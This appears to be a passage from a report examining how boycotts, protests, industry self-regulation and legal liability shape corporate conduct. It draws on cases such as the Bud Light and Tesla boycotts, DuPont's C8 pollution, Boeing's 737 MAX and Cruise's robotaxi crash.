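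Campaigners can reduce a company's sales directly. When black students held sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960, regular customers stayed away. A manager at Woolworth's, one of the stores, put the cost at about $200,000 and said that profits had halved that year. The stores eventually agreed to integrate. Other campaigns work through investors. Protesters targeted the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel in 1991 after it dismissed its gay employees. There was no evidence that sales fell, but the share price dropped far more that January than would be expected from the market's movement, and shareholders demanded a policy against discrimination.

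Officials can impose much larger costs. The Long Island Lighting Company had public support when it first planned a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, protesters shifted the debate from energy supply to safety and emergency planning, and costs rose until the company abandoned the plant. Unhappy staff can also strike or leave, and new staff can become harder to recruit.

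### When customers stop buying

Most bad publicity reduces a company's sales very little. Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, examined store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020. News of poor environmental or social conduct often reduced visits to a store by less than one a day, and the effect soon faded, according to the Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*.

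How long customers stay away matters as much as how many leave. Suppose 20% of a company's customers are angry and half of them stop buying. The company loses about 0.6% of its yearly sales if they return after three weeks, and 10% if they stay away all year.

A boycott can even increase sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand in the United States, praised President Trump. His critics called for a boycott, and his supporters called for a "buycott", or buying Goya's products to show support. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) measured the combined effect using household purchase records. The boycott got more attention than the buycott on social media and in the news, but Goya's sales rose by 22%, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

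Goya's core customers are Latino and tend to vote Democratic, yet they did not significantly reduce their purchases, perhaps partly because some of the products were hard to replace. Jura Liaukonyte told WUSF (2023), a Florida radio station, that the boycott worked best against products with close substitutes in shops, such as beans, and less well against Goya's adobo seasoning. Most of the people who bought more were not regular customers, and they had little reason to keep buying once they had made their point.

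In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, and conservatives called for a boycott. Sales fell by 28% over the next three months, with larger falls in Republican counties, as Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024) report in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*. The trade magazine Brauwelt put the brewer's lost revenue in 2023 at more than $1 billion. Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton School said the lasting damage was an exception to decades of mostly failed consumer boycotts, according to Penn Today's *Bud Light boycott still hammers local distributors one year later*.

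Bud Light drinkers can switch to a very similar beer on the same shelf, often at a similar price. The brand also had many conservative customers to lose. Brauwelt notes that its customers were more politically divided than those of Modelo, Corona and Heineken, which were more popular among Democrats. A buycott did not make up for the lost sales. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) links this to a statement by the brewer's American chief executive that took neither side and so gave neither a reason to buy more.

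In Democratic counties, where fewer people had joined the boycott, the fall in Bud Light's sales grew over time. The three researchers' Harvard Business Review article suggests that retailers and distributors had given the beer less shelf space, which made it less visible even to people who had no objection to it. A boycott that lasts long enough to change what shops stock can therefore keep reducing sales after the boycotters lose interest.

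### Tesla and its owner's politics

The largest estimate of lost sales concerns Tesla, the electric carmaker run by Elon Musk. Musk bought the social network Twitter in October 2022, gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election and then led the Trump administration's effort to cut government spending. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025. Democrats had been much more likely than Republicans to buy a Tesla.

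Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, compared monthly car registrations in American counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Before October 2022, the gap in monthly Tesla purchases between a hypothetical county where everyone votes Democratic and one where everyone votes Republican was growing by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. Afterwards it shrank by about 0.05 a month. If the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, Musk's politics account for the difference of about 0.2. The effect builds up, so after 30 months the Democratic county would be buying about six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than it would have without his politics.

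Over the same period, for every 100 Tesla sales lost in Democratic counties, people there bought about 98 additional electric or hybrid cars from other makers. Buyers apparently still wanted an electric or hybrid car but chose a different brand.

By this method, Tesla lost 1.02 million American sales between October 2022 and April 2025. The four economists also estimated a loss of 1.26 million by tracking the gap between purchases of Teslas and purchases of other electric and hybrid cars, which cancels out any growth in Democrats' demand for such cars in general. Both estimates rest on the assumption that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican buyers, but a poll suggested that allowing for such an effect would change them by less than a tenth.

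Industry analysts were sceptical of the estimate, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla sold about 1.5 million cars in America during those two and a half years. Adding the estimated lost sales would bring the total to at least 2.5 million, or a million a year, while Tesla's best year was about 671,000. Kenneth Gillingham, one of the study's economists, replied that Tesla could have made that many cars.

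Under both methods, the estimated Musk effect also includes anything else that turned Democrats away from Tesla more than Republicans after October 2022. Tesla's models were ageing while competitors launched new ones, and if the new models appealed especially to Democrats, the estimates are too high. The working paper had also not been peer reviewed. But even a quarter of the lower estimate would be a serious loss, at about 250,000 cars, or a sixth of what Tesla sold.

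Tesla and Bud Light both offended existing customers who could easily switch. Goya's critics had fewer good substitutes for some of its products, and its regular customers mostly stayed. Musk also kept giving his critics new reasons to be angry, while the Goya controversy lasted for a single news cycle. People also buy cars rarely, so someone who chooses another make may not buy another car for years.

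These boycotts show that customers will punish a company for something that has no effect on what they buy, which is more than the share-price evidence would suggest. But none of them was about a dangerous product or injuries to strangers. Republicans and Democrats punished opposite things, and in each case buyers were defending their own political identity. They may not react the same way to a harm that offends neither party in particular, such as a small increase in the risk of a distant accident.

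### Publicity and concessions

Campaigners can hurt a company without reducing its sales if they worry its investors. Between 1962 and 1990, the New York Times reported 342 protests against listed American companies for which daily share prices are available. From 20 days before a protest to five days after it, the target's share price fell on average by about 1% more than the market's movement predicted. Excluding protests that coincided with other important company news, the average fall was 0.4%, or $40 million for a company worth $10 billion.

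The subject of a protest mattered more than its size. Protests about the treatment of workers reduced share prices by about four percentage points more than otherwise similar protests, and those about consumers by about five and a half. Protests over environmental or moral issues had no clear additional effect. Investors seem to have reacted most when a protest suggested trouble with people the company depended on, as they do when misconduct comes to light.

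Share prices fell further when news reports of a protest were longer, by about a tenth of a percentage point for each extra paragraph. They fell less at companies that had received a lot of coverage in the previous year, perhaps because investors already knew about the protesters' complaints. The number of marchers made no clear difference. Calls for a boycott didn't either, possibly because investors had learned that most boycotts do not reduce sales.

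Companies nevertheless give in to some boycotts. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy media attention, and the effect was stronger for companies whose reputations had recently declined. A company with a strong reputation has more to lose, but it may expect customers to dismiss one accusation. After a recent scandal, managers may fear that another accusation will confirm what people already suspect.

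Newspapers do not report every boycott, and the ones they ignore probably fail more often, so we cannot infer from these results how often boycotts succeed in general. Media attention may strengthen a boycott, but strong boycotts may also attract more attention. King (2011) notes that researchers usually explain the influence of boycotts and protests by their power to disrupt a target's resources and routines. But a company that expects the publicity to continue may give in before it has lost many customers.

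Politicians pay attention to this publicity too. After a boycott, targeted companies gave significantly less money to political campaigns, and politicians returned a larger share of the contributions. A company losing political support has more reason to fear new laws. Large campaigns against American companies in the 1990s and early 2000s were also more successful when they had government support or close media scrutiny, and when they chose highly visible targets.

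### Wages in Indonesian factories

A concession matters little unless it changes conditions for the people the campaign was meant to help. One of the best tests of this comes from Indonesia, where factories made shoes and clothes for Nike, Reebok and Adidas in the 1990s. Activists publicized the low pay there, and the number of newspaper articles about Indonesian sweatshops rose from almost none in 1990 to a peak in 1996.

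Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, used Indonesia's manufacturing census to follow wages at these and other factories. Activists focused on textiles, clothing and footwear, particularly factories that supplied foreign brands. The table shows average yearly pay for production workers, in 1996 dollars.

| Type of factory | 1990 | 1996 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
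| Exporters of textiles, clothing and footwear | $623 | $886 | $263 |
| Exporters of other goods | $824 | $905 | $81 |
| Domestic producers of textiles, clothing and footwear | $459 | $613 | $154 |
| Domestic producers of other goods | $483 | $661 | $178 |

Pay rose by $182 more at the exporters that most concerned activists than at other exporters. Among domestic producers, which had no foreign brand for activists to target, pay in textiles, clothing and footwear rose slightly less than in other industries. A general boom in those industries is therefore unlikely to explain the extra $182.

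Harrison and Scorse then compared factories within the textile, clothing and footwear industries. Real wages rose 20–25% more at foreign-owned and exporting factories in the districts where activists concentrated their efforts than at similar factories elsewhere. Skilled workers, who were not the focus of the campaigns, received no such increase. But activists did not choose these districts at random, so wages there might have risen faster for some other reason.

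The Indonesian government was also raising the minimum wage, partly because the United States had threatened to withdraw trade privileges. Because the increase applied nationwide, it cannot easily explain why wages rose faster in the targeted districts. It added roughly another 25% to real wages across manufacturing. But fewer than half of domestic factories paid an average wage above the legal minimum in the mid-1990s, so many workers also missed out on the minimum wage because the government did not enforce it.

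Economists such as Jagdish Bhagwati had warned that such campaigns could hurt the workers they were meant to help, because employers might respond to higher wages by cutting jobs. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), an earlier working paper, found that the higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, but that the campaigns did not reduce it. Targeted factories were more likely to close, but those that stayed open hired enough workers to make up for the losses.

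The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), also found no significant effect on employment, but it found that investment and profits fell at targeted factories and that small factories were more likely to close. Businesses therefore gave up profit to protect a reputation, although the factories bore at least some of the cost and the reputation belonged largely to the brands they supplied.

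A brand might still insist on higher wages to protect its profit. Suppose a raise at a factory with 1,000 workers would cost $200 per worker a year, or $200,000 in all. If the brand it supplies makes $50 million a year in profit from American customers, the raise is worth paying for if it prevents an expected loss of at least 0.4% of that profit. A factory that sells unbranded shirts locally has no such profit to protect.

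This is some of the strongest evidence that a campaign can make a company pay to help people who have little power over it. The factory workers could not have put much pressure on Nike themselves, and Nike's customers would have known little about them without the activists. But the workers who benefited made products with a famous name, and their wages were easy to measure because the government was already recording them.

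### Whether companies keep their promises

Many campaigns end with a promise that the company has years to fulfil. Animal welfare groups, for instance, have persuaded hundreds of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Many of the American companies made their pledges in 2015 and 2016, with a deadline of 2025. They got good publicity immediately, but most of the cost would come years later, when the campaigners might have moved on.

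Welfare groups such as the Humane League and Compassion in World Farming have therefore kept tracking the pledges and publishing companies' progress. These groups depend heavily on what companies choose to report. If a company stops publishing figures, outsiders may not know whether it has fallen behind or has met its target and simply stopped reporting. A fulfilment rate that leaves out companies that don't report will probably be too high, because companies that keep their promises usually want people to know.

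The number of hens gives a rougher but more independent check. At the start of 2025, well under half of American laying hens lived outside cages, although the pledges together required a majority. Company pledges don't account for all of the progress, because states such as California had banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Some companies may have fallen behind because bird flu and high egg prices had made the change more expensive, but a pledge offers little protection if a company keeps it only when it turns out to be cheap.

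Breaking a pledge may bring a company as much bad publicity as refusing to make it would have, but only if someone notices. Campaigners therefore need the money and patience to keep checking on a company after the news coverage has ended. Promises to make a product safer are harder to check than promises about eggs, because an outsider can count hens but may be unable to see how carefully a company tests its products.

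### When one company's failure damages the others

Tesla's competitors gained from its troubles because buyers blamed Musk, but competitors lose too when buyers blame a whole category of companies. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues, compared American sales of other German cars with those of cars from elsewhere after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. It concluded that the scandal had reduced sales and share prices at BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. Volkswagen had damaged the reputation of German engineering, which they all used to sell cars.

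Some of this suspicion may have been reasonable. A buyer who learns that one German carmaker cheated might suspect that others faced the same temptation and used similar technology. In 2020 Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to settle American claims that it had also installed software to cheat diesel emissions tests. The lost sales therefore hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, as well as at least one that may have cheated and that buyers had reason to distrust. Either way, each company had a financial interest in how the others behaved but no power to inspect them.

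After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the operators of American nuclear plants feared that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against every plant in the country. Before the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which describes how the operators saw their position.

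INPO sends experienced staff, many of them from other companies' plants, to examine how a plant is run. It then grades the plant and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, so if an operator is careless, its peers find out. The operators' mutual insurer also takes the grades into account, so a poor grade directly costs the operator money. If these pressures aren't enough, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can shut the plant down.

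INPO had repeatedly criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the board of the company that ran the plant, and senior executives left. According to Rees, the industry's own inspectors were much more effective when the company knew that a regulator might act.

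American plants became more reliable and had fewer emergency shutdowns in the years after INPO was created. But the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. The history is therefore better evidence of how an industry can discipline its members than of how much INPO improved safety.

Chemical companies had a similar reason to act. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked a poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The public became more suspicious of the whole industry. In 1988 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport, and required its members to sign up.

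In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme using US government records of toxic releases from factories. They found that members did not reduce pollution faster than chemical companies outside the programme. Members had also tended to pollute more to begin with, which should have made it easier for them to improve, since a factory that has done little about pollution usually has some cheap ways to reduce it.

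The comparison is imperfect because companies chose whether to belong to the association, and its members may have differed from other companies in ways the records don't capture. Responsible Care might also have pushed the rest of the industry to improve, which would hide some of its effect. Still, the comparison gives little reason to believe that signing the codes changed what members did.

### Why nuclear inspections worked better

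Both industries had suffered a disaster that threatened all their members, so fear for a shared reputation cannot explain the difference. When King and Lenox studied Responsible Care in the 1990s, it relied largely on companies to assess themselves, and the association did not expel members who did badly. A chemical company could therefore use the programme's name to reassure the public and leave the expensive improvements to others. Nuclear operators, by contrast, faced inspectors who could make trouble for them with their peers, insurer and regulator.

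In the earlier example of ten equal companies, a company that caused the industry a loss of 100 bore only 10 of it. Suppose cutting corners saves that company 15 but is certain to cause an accident of that size. The company gains 5, so it cuts corners. A code of conduct doesn't change this if nobody checks. If inspectors always catch the company before it saves anything, it has no reason to try. If they always catch it, but only afterwards, an additional penalty of more than 5 makes cutting corners unprofitable. If accidents happen only one time in ten, the company's own expected loss falls from 10 to 1, so the penalty has to exceed 14.

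The nuclear operators also had unusually strong reasons to accept such penalties. Most were local monopolies at the time, so they could share information about faults without helping a competitor win customers. American law required all of them to contribute if an accident at any plant caused damage beyond the operator's own insurance. With only a few dozen operators, all using broadly similar technology, it was practical to inspect every one and compare the results.

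There were more chemical companies than nuclear operators, and they made thousands of different products and competed for customers. A company that spent heavily on safety might lose business to one that did not, and it could not easily tell whether its competitors were keeping to the agreement. AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies, so they would probably find it difficult to discipline one another without a regulator's backing.

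INPO's success also suggests that publishing inspection records is not always necessary. INPO keeps its plant grades confidential, partly so that staff will speak openly to inspectors about mistakes. Unlike a diner choosing a restaurant, a household with only one electricity supplier could do little with a nuclear plant's grade. The grades had to reach people who understood them and could put pressure on plant owners, namely other chief executives in the industry, insurers and government officials.

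## What company records show about decisions on safety

Figures on share prices, injuries and boycotts rarely show what managers knew when they made a decision, or which alternatives they rejected. Lawsuits and official inquiries sometimes do, because they force companies to hand over internal memos and emails. One of the fullest such records concerns the chemical company DuPont.

### DuPont and C8

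Starting in 1951, DuPont used PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. C8 does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from the resulting lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew and what it stood to gain.

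By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981, 3M, which supplied the chemical, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two of the babies had similar defects. The company moved female workers out of the C8 unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and from public fountains nearby, and tests found C8 in it.

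That May, the heads of nine DuPont business units met at headquarters with the chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. They could stop using C8, keep using it but destroy the emissions, or carry on as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using C8, but they carried on as before, and the company later more than doubled production.

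The campaign group EWG reports that, according to the memo of the meeting, the decision would depend on "corporate image, and corporate liability". The only liability considered was what DuPont would add from then on, since the company was "already liable for the past 32 years". This reasoning makes a long-running harm harder to end, because a company that stops causing the harm is still liable for what it has already done.

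The memo also recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard. It left out important findings, so some people at the meeting may have sincerely believed this.

### The price of an incinerator

According to the memo, an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales discounted the running costs at 5.6%, the interest rate after expected inflation. At that rate, $1 million a year forever is worth 1 ÷ 0.056, or nearly $18 million, and construction brings their total to $18.8 million. DuPont's managers thought that replacing C8 would endanger profits of $100–200 million a year, which the two researchers valued at about $1.1 billion in 1984. The incinerator would have let DuPont keep those profits for less than 2% of their value.

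Preventing the pollution would have cost far less than the harm C8 did to society. Shapira and Zingales estimated that harm at $369 million in 1984 dollars, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and excluding environmental damage.

The cost to DuPont's shareholders depended on how much of this the company would have to pay for, and when. The table lists DuPont's main payments up to 2017 and their 1984 values, calculated at the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales used.

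| Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water settlement, with a health study and medical monitoring (2005) | $457 million | $64 million |
| Settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency (2005) | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 personal claims (2017) | $671 million | $31 million |

Discounted to the date of the executives' meeting, the payments of more than $1.1 billion were worth only about $100 million. The largest payment was worth less than half as much as the drinking-water settlement because it came 12 years after it. Spending $18.8 million to avoid a possible loss of $100 million makes financial sense only if the loss is at least 19% likely. If the executives thought the chance was lower than that, they would have expected polluting to be more profitable.

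The 19% depends on the discount rate and on which settlements are counted. Discounting at 13.5%, the yield on ten-year government bonds at the time of the meeting, lowers the 1984 value of both the incinerator and the later payments, and raises the break-even chance to about 27%. Including later settlements lowers it. In 2024 a court approved a payment of $1.185 billion by DuPont and two companies spun off from it to public water systems, according to ASDWA's *Judge Approves Settlement Requiring DuPont, Chemours, and Corteva to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2024). The three companies also settled with New Jersey, in a deal that DuPont (2025) valued at about $500 million. Chemours, the spin-off that took over the Teflon business, then reached a federal settlement worth at least $450 million, according to Fortune's *US says chemical maker Chemours will pay $450M in penalties and relief* (2026). These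 settlements also cover other sites and related chemicals, but even if the executives had foreseen all of them and blamed them entirely on the 1984 decision, the settlements would have added only about $50 million in 1984 money and lowered the break-even chance to about 13%.

The calculation also leaves out any loss of reputation. If DuPont had expected reputational losses as large as its legal payments, the break-even chance would have been half as high, but the share-price studies suggest that polluters' reputational losses are much smaller. An incinerator might not have been enough, because C8 also reached people through the river and the landfills. A more expensive clean-up would have made polluting even more attractive to DuPont, but it would still have been worthwhile for society at several times the incinerator's price.

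### The chance of being held to account

Shapira and Zingales find it hard to imagine that the executives put the chance of being held to account above 19%. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they reported risks they had concealed. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years, so companies had evidently been hiding many risks without being caught.

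It took several pieces of bad luck for DuPont to be caught. Farmers whose cattle had died happened to have a family connection to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team used money from an earlier settlement to offer residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and about 65,000 people took part. The resulting study linked C8 to six diseases and made the 2017 settlement possible.

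If each of these four events had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time. The total chance of exposure must have been higher than the chance of this one route, because there were others. For instance, a 3M employee had already reported concerns about the chemical to the regulator. Nobody knows what the executives believed the chance to be. DuPont's documents called C8 the company's "number one legal issue", but the article dates that phrase to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another, so it is uncertain evidence of what the executives expected in 1984.

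### Why a respected company chose it

DuPont had a distinguished board, scored well on corporate governance measures and had a reputation for planning ahead. Its executives held share options, which gave them a reason to care about the company's value. An earlier version of the study, which Shapira and Zingales summarized in 2017, therefore ruled out bad governance as the explanation. Investors usually call governance good when it makes managers serve shareholders, and here shareholders could expect to gain from the pollution.

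Good governance in that sense does not guarantee that directors know what is happening. The documents contain no sign that the board or the chief executive took an active part in the decision. Even Bilott, after questioning a later chief executive under oath, concluded that this executive had apparently not known the worst about C8 at the time.

The company treated its workers much more carefully than its neighbours. It set strict exposure limits for employees before the 1984 meeting, and the executives heard assurances that exposure was below those limits. The memo contains no such assurance about people who drank the local water. We would expect this of a company that depended on its workers and could ignore its neighbours, though it also had clearer legal duties to its employees.

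DuPont could conceal the risks of C8 with little effort. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study C8 further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down. When tests found C8 above DuPont's own limit of one part per billion, the company raised the limit to 150. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made concealment easier because it presumed that existing chemicals were safe unless someone produced evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of the evidence.

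The delay also protected the people responsible. Shapira and Zingales found that 19 of the 29 people who were directors in 1984 had died or retired by 2003, when the press first gave C8 serious attention. They found no article that blamed any of the others. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later chaired Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability.

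### Johnson & Johnson: Tylenol

Since 1943, Johnson & Johnson has had a written credo that puts the people who use its products first and shareholders last. Business schools often teach its response to the Tylenol poisonings as proof that the company meant this.

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, that someone had filled with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson began by recalling individual batches, although the usual version of the story is that it consulted its credo and immediately pulled every bottle in the country off the shelves. The national recall came about five days after investigators had linked the first deaths to Tylenol. By then, Chicago had ordered shops to stop selling it and a report of poisoned capsules had come from California. James Burke, the chief executive, later said federal officials had at first advised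 against a national recall, for fear of encouraging the poisoner and alarming the public.

The recall was still remarkable. It covered about 31 million bottles, with a retail value of more than $100 million, although the poisoner had apparently tampered with only a few bottles, in the shops. Johnson & Johnson brought Tylenol back within weeks in tamper-evident packaging. The brand's share of the painkiller market had fallen from over a third to under a tenth, but it recovered most of the loss within a year.

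But the company also went back to selling capsules, which customers liked but a poisoner could still open and refill. In 1986 a woman in New York died after taking a Tylenol capsule containing cyanide. The company stopped selling non-prescription capsules only after her death.

The Tylenol recall is poor evidence that the company would put safety ahead of profit, because both favored a recall. Tylenol was one of its most profitable products, and customers across the country knew about the deaths. Few people would have bought the bottles if the company had left them on the shelves. None of this makes the credo insincere.

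### Johnson & Johnson: talc

Johnson & Johnson's baby powder contained talc, a mineral that can lie close to asbestos in the ground. Asbestos causes cancer. In 2018 Reuters reported, from internal documents and court records, that some tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had found small amounts of asbestos in the company's talc, and that the company had not told regulators about those results. A review that Shapira and Zingales cite likewise concluded that the company had hidden information about asbestos. The company denies this and maintains that its powder was safe and free of asbestos. Scientists still disagree about whether talc without asbestos causes ovarian cancer.

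Johnson & Johnson had sold a safer baby powder, made from cornstarch, since 1980, so dropping talc would have meant losing some sales and paying for the changeover. It would also have led people to ask what was wrong with the old powder. The company stopped selling talc baby powder in the United States and Canada in 2020 and in the rest of the world in 2023. By then tens of thousands of people had sued. The company tried three times to settle their claims through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary, and the courts rejected all three attempts. In the last, rejected in 2025, it offered roughly $9 billion.

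The company had the same credo in the baby powder and Tylenol cases, and customers were at risk in both. But people could connect the harm to the product much sooner in the Tylenol case. Cyanide kills within minutes, whereas cancers caused by asbestos usually appear decades after exposure, and the same types of cancer can have other causes. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of $9 billion in 2025 was worth about $120 million in 1980. That is close to the cost of the Tylenol recall, but the recall protected sales that the company would otherwise have lost within weeks.

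The comparison is limited because different executives managed the two products over different periods, and the talc decisions stretched over half a century. Nobody knows what Burke and his colleagues would have done if the Tylenol deaths had taken 30 years to appear.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to the Airbus A320neo, a fuel-efficient new version of the A320. It responded with the 737 MAX, which had larger engines than earlier 737s. To make the new plane handle like the old ones, engineers added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

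Boeing promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the 737 MAX. Such training is expensive and takes pilots out of service. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it delivered if regulators required simulator training, according to a congressional report quoted by AirInsight. CBS News reports that up to $400 million was at stake in the contract.

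The same congressional report found that Boeing had tried not to present MCAS as a new function, because a new function would have brought more scrutiny and perhaps simulator training. In 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful. Within hours of approving the redesign, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Employees had asked about MCAS activating repeatedly in a simulator and relying on a single sensor, but Boeing did not investigate thoroughly.

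In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for similar reasons, killing 157 people, and authorities around the world grounded the model.

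By January 2020 Boeing had estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and higher production costs. Later estimates exceed $20 billion, before counting cancelled orders. If a disaster costs $20 billion, saving $400 million is profitable only if it raises the chance of such a disaster by less than 2 percentage points. The true saving was larger, because other airlines would have wanted concessions too. Even so, Boeing's decisions probably left even its shareholders worse off, which was not clearly true of C8.

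The record contains no meeting like DuPont's, at which executives compared the options. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing, and weak oversight by the FAA. Engineers assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and correct it within seconds. Managers working under that assumption could treat simulator training as a cost with little benefit, and the pressure to avoid that cost gave them a reason not to question the assumption.

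Boeing has faced light legal consequences for the crashes. In 2021 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA, but most of that went to airlines, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In November 2025 the same judge dismissed the charge at the department's request, after Boeing promised a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal. Boeing entered 2026 without a criminal conviction over the crashes. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, lost his job in 2019 but left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits.

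### Cruise after the crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Early news reports wrongly suggested that the taxi had caused the accident, and Cruise began correcting them. By the next morning, some employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that they did not tell the colleagues who were due to brief regulators. Those colleagues showed officials a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging. According to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, they had meant to show the full video, but connection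 problems interrupted it in some meetings. Cruise never corrected what it had told the press.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had withheld the footage. In its report, the law firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The firm found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Cruise and General Motors were both clients of the firm, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none from General Motors.

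Cruise could have told officials about the dragging in a few sentences. They might have suspended its permit anyway, since a car that drags an injured person is dangerous whether or not its maker admits it. But Cruise would have kept the regulators' trust, which it needed to get its permit back. The company withdrew its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other senior staff. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Its state and federal fines totaled only about $2 million. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, and blamed the cost and growing competition. The crash was not the only reason, but more than a year of lost progress had made the business harder to justify.

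The law firm blamed the "myopic focus" of Cruise's staff on the media's mistake about who had caused the accident. In defending the company's reputation on that point, they lost the trust of the regulators who could shut it down. Companies that care a great deal about their reputation may be more tempted to hide a failure.

### How the cases fit the theory

The table sets each case against the five conditions under which reputation should restrain a firm.

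| Case | Could others see the conduct? | Did the victims do business with the firm? | Did the firm look far enough ahead? | Did the decision-makers bear the loss? | Could the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, C8 | Not until the early 2000s | Mostly not | Perhaps, but the main payments were 21 and 33 years away | No | Yes |
| Tylenol | Within days | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Talc | Not for decades | Yes | Unclear | Mostly not | Yes, though it tried to use a subsidiary's bankruptcy |
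| 737 MAX | Not until the crashes | Yes, through the airlines | Apparently not | In part | Yes |
| Cruise | Within three weeks | No | No | Yes | Only with General Motors' money |

Tylenol is the only case that meets all five conditions, and the only one in which the company promptly took the expensive precaution. The talc and 737 MAX cases suggest that the prospect of harming customers is not enough to restrain a firm if nobody can see the danger in time.

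Like DuPont's victims, Cruise's victim was a stranger to the company, but Cruise lost its business within weeks. Cruise needed a permit to operate, which a regulator could withdraw as soon as it learned what had happened, whereas DuPont needed no comparable permission to keep using C8. If the law gives officials this power and they have the information to use it, a company may have as much reason to protect strangers as to protect its customers.

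The table has only five cases for five conditions, so it can illustrate the theory but hardly test it. Hindsight also makes it easy to conclude that managers didn't look far enough ahead.

### What famous cases leave out

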